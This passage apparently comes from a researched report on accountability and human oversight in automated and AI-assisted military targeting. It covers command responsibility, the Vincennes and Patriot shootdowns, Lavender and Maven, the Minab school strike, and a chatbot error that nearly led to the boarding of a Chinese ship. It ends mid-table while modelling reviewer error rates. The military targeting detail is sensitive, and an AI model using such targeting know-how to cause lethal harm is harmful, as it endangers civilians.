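A common reply is that the law can already hold commanders responsible. Under command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Commanders also decide where to use a system, how fast their staff must work and how much training they get. They usually have more control over the causes of a mistake than operators do, so holding them responsible avoids blaming operators for failures they had little control over.

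Bo notes that many people see command responsibility as a cure for the accountability gap. The doctrine works well when operators knowingly let the software attack civilians and their commander ignores it, but badly when an operator makes an honest mistake, because the operator may then have committed no crime that the commander could have prevented. Treating the software as the subordinate doesn't help, since a weapon cannot commit a crime or face punishment.

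A commander may still be directly responsible for their own decisions. One who knows that the software mislabels buses and orders its use in a crowded city takes the same kind of risk as the operator who approves without looking, but on a larger scale and with more time to think. It is again hard to prove what the commander knew, especially if no one was assigned to report the software's mistakes upwards. A standing order could require those reports and name the officer who must suspend the system when its errors pass a set limit, which would make it much harder for that officer to claim not to have known.

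## What do the air-defence accidents show?

Air defence has the longest record of using machines that can identify and attack targets without human intervention. Some of its accidents are unusually well documented because the computers recorded data that investigators could compare with what the crew reported.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board, and the *Vincennes* shot it down seven minutes after takeoff.

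The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that can track many aircraft at once. The table uses the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) to compare data from the Aegis tapes with what the crew did. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
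|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | An aircraft leaves Bandar Abbas, sending a type of code that airliners use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | It climbs through 6,000 feet, sending the same code | The identification supervisor sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | It climbs through 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
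| 10:22 | It reaches 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | It climbs through 11,000 feet | An operator starts reporting that it is descending |
| 10:24 | It is at nearly 13,000 feet, 10 miles away | The captain fires two missiles |

The first of the crew's two main errors was identifying the airliner as an F-14. The identification supervisor had a device that sent a coded query to a chosen area and displayed any reply. He pointed it at the airliner over Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The device did not follow the airliner automatically, so it was still querying the airport after the airliner had left. The reply it picked up, a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner.

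The second error was an operator's report that the aircraft was descending, when his readout should have shown it climbing. Investigators could not fully explain this. He may have read out the distance, which was falling, and others may have mistaken it for the altitude. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people already convinced of a threat unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. Several sailors later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner descended through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell to the sea.

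Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because it was not emitting radar signals that would mark it as a fighter. But it did not answer repeated radio warnings, probably because the pilot was busy with air traffic control and was not monitoring the emergency frequency. It also appeared to be off course because it was about 3 miles from the centre of its air corridor, which was 20 miles wide but drawn as a single line on the ship's display.

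The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew thought it was an airliner. So it was possible to reach the right answer with the information available. But the *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading towards it, so its captain had more attention to spare and less to lose by waiting.

### Did the crew trust Aegis too much?

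Later writers have given conflicting accounts of this case. Kania wrote in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018) that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much to object. Kahn and colleagues wrote in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to recognise this.

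The inquiry contradicts both accounts of the identification. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgement. A sailor typed a colleague's mistaken conclusion, "F-14", as a label on one of the ship's large computer displays.

On the altitude, the record clearly favours Kahn and colleagues. Aegis had the right figure throughout, and the investigators concluded that Captain Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Rogers and his adviser on air threats trusted their colleagues too much, which is not quite algorithm aversion, because nobody seems to have considered the computer's figure and rejected it. The adviser testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers seldom used his own readout because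 he thought his operators were better trained to read it.

The design of the displays made this more likely. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to find it among other figures on a small readout. Investigators could not recover what the captain's and adviser's consoles had displayed. They recommended putting altitude on the large screens and making the identification device follow the selected aircraft. Better displays would have helped even if such flaws stemmed from how the Navy bought the system, as *Machine Failing* argues.

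Crowe doubted that correct information would have saved the airliner. He argued that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. He censured the adviser for failing to check it, but the Defense Secretary had the censure withdrawn.

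Crist's view seems more likely. Rogers had already delayed once because the evidence was incomplete, which suggests he was still weighing it. The investigators also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. If Crowe was right, the problem was worse than a mistaken report, because the rules would have led a ship to fire on almost any silent airliner that flew towards it during a battle.

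Those rules followed a missed threat in May 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark*. Commanders afterwards received clearer authority to fire first, which lowered the threshold for firing.

The inquiry's verdict on blame deserves some caution, since the American military was judging itself. The inquiry found no culpable conduct on the ship and held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near the fighting. Its findings about the tapes are more convincing because they contradicted the Navy's own sailors, whose first reports from the *Vincennes* had described a descending F-14.

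### A Tornado labelled as a missile

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer supplied the wrong identification. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. The battery sent an identification query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

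The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors. The software recognised missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to the query. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

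The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display. The board also found that the battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of identification that all coalition aircraft used, and judged that this had made the accident more likely. But loading those codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

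Other information might still have saved the aircraft. The battery's main communications equipment was in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding traffic. The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But Patriot crews learned to fire early and trust the system, and this crew believed a missile was about to hit them.

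US Central Command found no negligence. Its investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They blamed the transponder for the misidentification. Central Command's finding about the crew is compatible with the British one. The soldiers may have made no error, given what they knew and how the Army had trained them. The clearest human errors came earlier, when people set the criteria, planned the aircraft's route without considering the batteries' fields of fire, and sent the battery to war without its radios.

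### The second jet

On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. Two batteries had mistaken his jet for an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Having two batteries identify the jet did not prevent the error, perhaps because both used similar software or shared information.

Investigators found that soldiers had also broken standard procedures for launching the missiles, but the published summary did not explain how. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

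Accounts differ on what the operators did. CNA's 2018 report describes the battery as firing automatically, but its 2019 report, quoted by Brookings, describes an operator who approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If the later account is right, this is a better example of automation bias than the *Vincennes*, but it is a clear example only if the operator had information that pointed to a friendly jet and enough time to examine it.

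### Why training did not follow automation

Crews gave such uncritical approval partly because the Army had not told them about a known software problem. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had fitted the system to its operators, reports that a series of tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the Army did not include a warning in crews' training or procedures, so crews could go on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

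Hawley gives several reasons why nobody redesigned the job. Engineers automated Patriot bit by bit over 25 years, so the crew changed from operators into supervisors with no obvious moment to start training them differently. The designers had paid little attention to which tasks would be left for people or whether people could do them. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 then made its faults seem less urgent.

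Hawley adds that the Army's rote drills hid the problem, because the Army also used them to assess crews. A crew that did well in these drills looked ready for combat, even if it had never practised a case where the software was wrong. The Army's inquiry concluded that the weapon was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

Automation was not the only cause. According to an Army briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

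Hawley was explaining a failure after it had happened, which makes it easy to select the decisions that seem to lead up to it. Other units had the same history but did not shoot down an allied aircraft. Still, his point about the tests depends little on hindsight, because the Army had evidence of the fault beforehand and operators cannot calibrate their trust in a system if nobody tells them how it fails.

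### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did very well against its intended targets in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that US and allied batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

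Hawley counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which the two friendly jets made up 18%. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so Patriots shot down one for roughly every 20,500 flights. Many of those flights may have been outside Patriot's range, while others passed several batteries, and the board thought batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. When real targets are rare, a large share of shots can therefore be mistaken even if the error rate per observation is very low.

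Like the fratricide share of casualties, the 18% depends on how much the enemy attacks. If Patriots had engaged 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two jets would have made up 0.2% of engagements. An automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks can therefore look much safer during such attacks than when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

The board also criticised the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in exercises before the war, and the poor links between air-defence units. It recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more control by Patriot's operators. If operators have only the computer's symbol and the lack of an identification reply to judge by, they may make the same mistake more slowly, so extra control and better links between units are most useful together.

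The board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. A count of only the mistakes made with Patriot would omit this incident, although poor information about who was where could contribute both to those mistakes and to attacks on Patriot batteries.

The Army later changed its procedures. According to Brookings, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This should prevent some mistakes, but the rule depends on how the computer labels the target. The computer had labelled both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles, so the rule alone would probably not have saved either aircraft.

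### Patriot and Aegis

Aegis can do much the same things as Patriot, including firing by itself unless somebody stops it. Kahn and colleagues compared the US Army's use of Patriot with the US Navy's use of Aegis to see whether an organisation's habits affect automation bias.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors helped to identify each contact, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the identification equipment might be faulty and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army leaned towards trusting the machine and the Navy towards trusting people, and that both approaches carry a risk of accidents.

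The difference in practice seems real, but these accidents can't show which approach is safer because the circumstances differed. The Patriot crews were watching for missiles among many friendly jets, while the *Vincennes* was exchanging gunfire near a foreign airport. The manual also appeared three years after the shootdown, so it may reflect lessons the Navy drew from that accident.

The manual also required crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if it gave no valid reply and time was short. Crews who follow this instruction can distrust their equipment and still fire too quickly. Distrust reduces false engagements only if crews can identify the contact another way or their orders let them wait.

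### The *Gettysburg* and Flight 752

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a threat over the Red Sea and shot it down with an SM-2 missile. The jet came from the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*, which the cruiser was accompanying. The Navy concluded that the shootdown was preventable despite the pressure of operations, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

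The cruiser also nearly hit a second friendly jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes both incidents to many problems, some of them systemic, so a single sailor's slip is an unlikely explanation. This does not show whether the crew trusted their equipment too much or too little, because saying that a ship misidentified a jet could mean that the software labelled it wrongly, that a sailor drew the wrong conclusion, or both.

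Airliners have remained at risk too. On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines this case alongside Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014.

Bode and Watts also catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems from around the world. They argue that each added feature has given operators less to do but made their job harder, and that armed forces have come to accept this as normal without openly deciding to. In their view, human control over particular attacks has sometimes become "meaningless", because the operator has neither the time nor the understanding to use it.

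Under one proposal, operators have real control only if they understand how the system chooses targets and where it goes wrong, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's output. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. Nobody had prepared them for the software's misclassifications, their communications equipment was missing, and they had a minute to question a system they had learned to trust.

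The *Vincennes* fits the argument less well. Its crew lacked time and misunderstood the situation, but the automated tracking was right and people introduced the main errors. Older equipment that required more manual work might have given them less accurate information and even less warning. Removing automation would therefore not necessarily restore control, though this doesn't refute Bode and Watts, who are concerned with the combined performance of people and machines.

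Their catalogue shows how widespread automated features are, and their cases show some ways control can fail, but neither shows how often it fails. They chose the cases because an aircraft had been lost, so systems that worked well for decades appear only in the catalogue.

### The engagements nobody investigates

Every lesson from these accidents is limited by which shootdowns get investigated. Investigators study a shootdown in detail when the victim is an airliner or a friendly jet, but they have much less reason to ask whether the crew checked the computer's advice when the missile hit an enemy. The crews that intercepted Iraqi missiles in 2003 came from the same Army, and some may have approved their shots just as quickly.

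Suppose an air force fires at 100 targets. The crew approve 80 of these shots without checking and check the other 20 carefully. Two shots hit friendly aircraft, both of them unchecked. These two accidents alone would be weak evidence that checking helped, though an inquiry would understandably blame the lack of it. If checking made no difference and every shot had a 2.5% chance of being a mistake, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.975²⁰) that none of the 20 checked shots went wrong.

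Decisions to hold fire are even harder to find, because a crew that recognises an airliner and lets it pass usually prompts no inquiry. The *Vincennes* investigators did collect one useful record of this kind, a count of the radio challenges that American ships in the region made to aircraft in the month before the shootdown. Of 150 challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews used to those proportions could easily have expected the next aircraft they challenged to be military.

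A ship's challenges can also endanger airliners in ways that a count of shootdowns would miss. That June, the frigate USS *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another airliner.

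## What has AI-assisted targeting shown in Gaza, Somalia and Iran?

The public evidence on the AI systems that have helped to choose targets in recent wars comes from journalists, groups that count casualties, and officials who mostly spoke anonymously. Armed forces have denied some of it. Nobody outside government can compare the systems' records with what their operators said, as investigators could with the crews' accounts after the air-defence shootdowns.

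### From data to a list of targets

The two best-known systems are Israel's Lavender and the US military's Maven Smart System. Both give suggestions to people who, according to the armed forces, make the decision.

Abraham (2024) described Lavender, software that rates people as possible targets, in an investigation for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a target. An officer then checked the name, and other software sent an alert when the target entered his home, where the air force often bombed him.

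Maven deals mainly with places and equipment. In the war with Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also suggested which unit was best placed to strike each target and drew up options for the attack, including munitions. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

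Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Intercept, the treaty would not cover Maven because the UN defines an autonomous weapon as a single system that both selects and strikes a target.

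### One name in ten

Abraham's sources said Israeli staff had checked a sample of several hundred names marked by Lavender and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers use the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the check was mainly to confirm the target was a man. At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

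The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that software helped organise data on suspected militants, but they disagree about whether it scored people and how carefully officers checked the results. The military has not published records that would settle either point.

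If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list, or 10%, were wrongly marked. That is a much larger share of the list than of Gaza's civilians. Gaza had a population of about 2.2 million, so Lavender could have judged 99.8% of its civilians correctly and still been wrong about one name in ten on the list. A 20-second check of a target's sex would have removed few of these mistakes, since most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men too.

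The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. Abraham's sources said that when commanders used a broader definition, the software began marking police officers and civil-defence workers. A sample drawn under one definition is weak evidence of the error rate under another.

Later reporting focused more on a different threshold, the number of bystanders commanders were willing to kill. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said its forces had followed the law.

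This limit could matter more than Lavender's accuracy. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes on marked men in their homes, and each strike kills the marked man and two bystanders, where the limit allows far more bystander deaths. If 10% of the marked men are not militants, the strikes kill ten misidentified men and 200 bystanders. Perfect software would spare the ten men, and perhaps the 20 bystanders killed with them, if the air force did not strike other homes instead. Halving the number of bystanders killed in each strike would spare 100 bystanders.

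A count of targeting errors would miss those bystanders' deaths, which were most of the harm in this example, because commanders had accepted them in advance. Many critics think the limit was far too high, but that criticism does not depend on anybody having misidentified a target.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military installed Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) used records kept by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to compare the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. The Intercept also published the investigation.

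| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

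The increase in harm per strike could be partly due to chance. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least this wide between the two rates would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

A harder problem is that the United States loosened its rules for strikes in the same year. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors.

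Looser rules alone could have produced every change in the table, because a lower threshold for firing normally leads to more strikes and a larger share of mistaken ones.

Maven may have added to the number of strikes, since its purpose was partly to find more targets, and faster. But analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first version's flickering labels, so Maven probably caused little of the early increase.

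The change in rules also makes it hard to show that Maven failed to help, because any increase in deaths from looser rules could hide a modest benefit. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, while Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

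Maven reportedly played a part in a strike in Syria in October 2019, during the US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha. Most of the US forces' surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, which Shabibi cites, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack on it.

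A survivor called Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding who was in it. Better detection can increase false engagements by drawing attention to people whom a less observant force would have left alone. The vehicle could equally have held armed men, so a fair assessment would also need to count the threats that such detections exposed.

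### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The staff had just announced that the school was closing because of the war. Many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children before the first missile hit.

Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a toll of at least 175 in March, before investigators and researchers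 had finished matching names.

The Intercept also reported, citing two unnamed officials, that a preliminary US inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Trump had publicly blamed Iran. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

The site had once been part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Yet Bloomberg reported that US databases still listed the site as a Guards facility in 2026. The New York Times suggested that one reason nobody had updated such records was that the Defense Intelligence Agency had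 traditionally paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, or to China and North Korea.

An intelligence analyst had noticed the school and written a note about it, but the people preparing the strike missed the note, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes these findings to a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry.

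Officials may also have received a more general warning. Three unnamed sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The software used to prepare targets had alerted them that the intelligence was out of date.

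If CNN's sources are right, staff could see that the intelligence needed checking and went ahead anyway, so better labelling of old records would not have been enough to save the school. How unreasonable that was depends partly on how many targets carried the same alert. If it appeared on half of a list of 1,000, for example, staff would have had to recheck 500 sites, and the alert would have been little help in working out which was most likely to be a school.

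There were also fewer people to do the rechecking. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had polled top commanders, and all of them wanted to keep the programme intact (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*). The Pentagon also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*).

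The lost staff might have caught this mistake, because their job was to check for civilians around planned targets and a recent satellite image would have shown a playground. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year, although some may have been defending their own work.

Speed probably mattered too, since US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but it is less convincing as a complete explanation. Because a school is a fixed site, staff could have checked it weeks before the war, unless they added it to the list at the last minute.

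### Was it people or software?

In March 2026, early accounts of the strike mostly blamed people for letting a record go out of date and failing to check it. The New York Times reported at the time that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were at fault.

In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software. Officials involved in the Pentagon review said that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. One newsletter's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), overstates these findings, because AI was one of several contributing factors and the officials were describing a review that the Pentagon had not released.

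The March and September accounts are compatible. The first explains where the false information came from, and the second helps explain why nobody corrected it. Overreliance also involves human choice, since a commander who lets software replace a check has made a decision, even if the software works as designed.

Maven may not have made a difference, since the same staff might have bombed the school without it. Before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reviewers also missed a mistaken location, and no AI was involved. No public account of Minab suggests that Maven misread an image, so its accuracy in bad weather, which Air Force Times puts below 30%, has little bearing on this case.

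However, Maven reportedly did work that used to take analysts hours. An analyst who spent an hour on the site would have had a good chance of opening a recent image or finding the note about the school. A slower staff would also have prepared fewer targets for the first day, and this one might not have been among them. Maven therefore probably contributed more by reducing the time and people involved in targeting than by making a mistake itself. This judgement is tentative because the evidence about what staff did is still secret.

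In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this shows only who had the authority to strike, not what that person knew about the site or whether anybody had time to question the recommendation.

### An inquiry without a published result

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which ran the war. Members of Congress said that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held on to it since, according to a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent. Three sources told CNN that in July leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that is standard after such a strike (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026).

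The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, nearly eight months after the strike. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, so a lack of basic facts does not easily explain the delay.

Until the Pentagon publishes the review, outsiders cannot check whether Maven displayed the site as an ordinary military target, who saw the alerts, or how long anyone spent on the approval. The officials who spoke to reporters may have described the review accurately, but each had some choice about which failures to mention.

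### More AI to check the intelligence

The US military has already changed how it prepares targets. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff also use more open-source intelligence, such as public information about civilian activity, and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

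More AI can be a reasonable response to overreliance on AI, because software is well suited to comparing thousands of old records with recent images, a dull task that people tend to neglect. At Minab, there was a mismatch to find, since a play area is hard to reconcile with a record of a military facility.

The benefit depends on the new check using different information from the old one. If Maven reviewed its recommendation against the same outdated database, it would usually repeat the mistake. Open-source intelligence helps because it comes from other sources, though there will be little of it where few people post online.

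Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a building as a possible school, an officer can remove the building from that day's target list. But unless somebody also corrects the database, the building may reappear on a later list, or on one at another headquarters that uses different software.

The new flags could also be ignored. If CNN's sources are right, staff had been warned about outdated intelligence but lacked the time or the will to act on the old alerts. Adding warnings without adding people may lead to more ignored warnings. Rose and Allam reported that the Pentagon was considering a partial return of its civilian-protection programme in August 2026, which might do more to ensure that somebody responds.

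The published accounts give no before-and-after figures for wrong targets, so the effect of the changes is unknown. Central Command could easily test them in an exercise by inserting old records of buildings that have since become schools or clinics, then counting how many the software flags and how many the staff remove. It would also need to count the real military targets the staff removed by mistake.

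### A Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026). The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up the answer in the military's usual report format, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

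The military had aircraft in the air and armed personnel preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since a boarding party could have inspected the cargo and left, but an armed boarding of a Chinese ship could also have ended in shooting.

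CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Putting a chatbot's answer in the usual format of an intelligence report makes it look as though somebody has already verified it, whereas on an analyst's screen it looks like something to verify. Officers who received the report had little reason to suspect that it contained a chatbot's guess, and rereading it more carefully would not have helped them. The officials who stopped the operation had to go back to the underlying intelligence.

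They also had time to do so, because sending aircraft and a boarding party to a ship takes a while. An officer approving air strikes at the pace Army leaders hoped Maven would allow might have had about a minute.

CNN found that military and intelligence organisations used different AI systems and safety procedures, and had no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Such a standard could require analysts to mark which conclusions came from a chatbot and attach the evidence for each, so that readers would at least know what to check.

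Two news accounts of the incident, both summarising the same CNN story, differ about whose mistake it was. Schuler wrote that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributed the mistake to the analyst. Whether a tally of machine errors included the incident would therefore depend on which account it was based on.

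## When does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship did what a human check is meant to do. But a reviewer can also miss a mistake, or add one by rejecting correct advice. Whether the check reduces error depends on how often each of these happens.

### The joint error rate

Suppose software is wrong in a share *m* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly overrides a share *o* of its correct answers. The mistakes that get through make up *m*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and the ones the reviewer adds make up (1 − *m*)*o*, so

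joint error = *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*o*.

If the software's error rate, *m*, is 5%, it gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A hasty reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes lets 30 through, and adds 38 by overriding 4% of the 950 correct answers. The joint error rate is 6.8%, which is worse than the software's 5% alone. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes and overrides only 1% of the correct answers lets 10 through and adds 9.5, for a joint rate of 1.95%.

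The check reduces total errors only if *mc* is greater than (1 − *m*)*o*. With software that is wrong 5% of the time, *c* has to be more than 19 times *o*. The better the software, the harder this is to achieve:

| Software alone | With the hasty reviewer | With the careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
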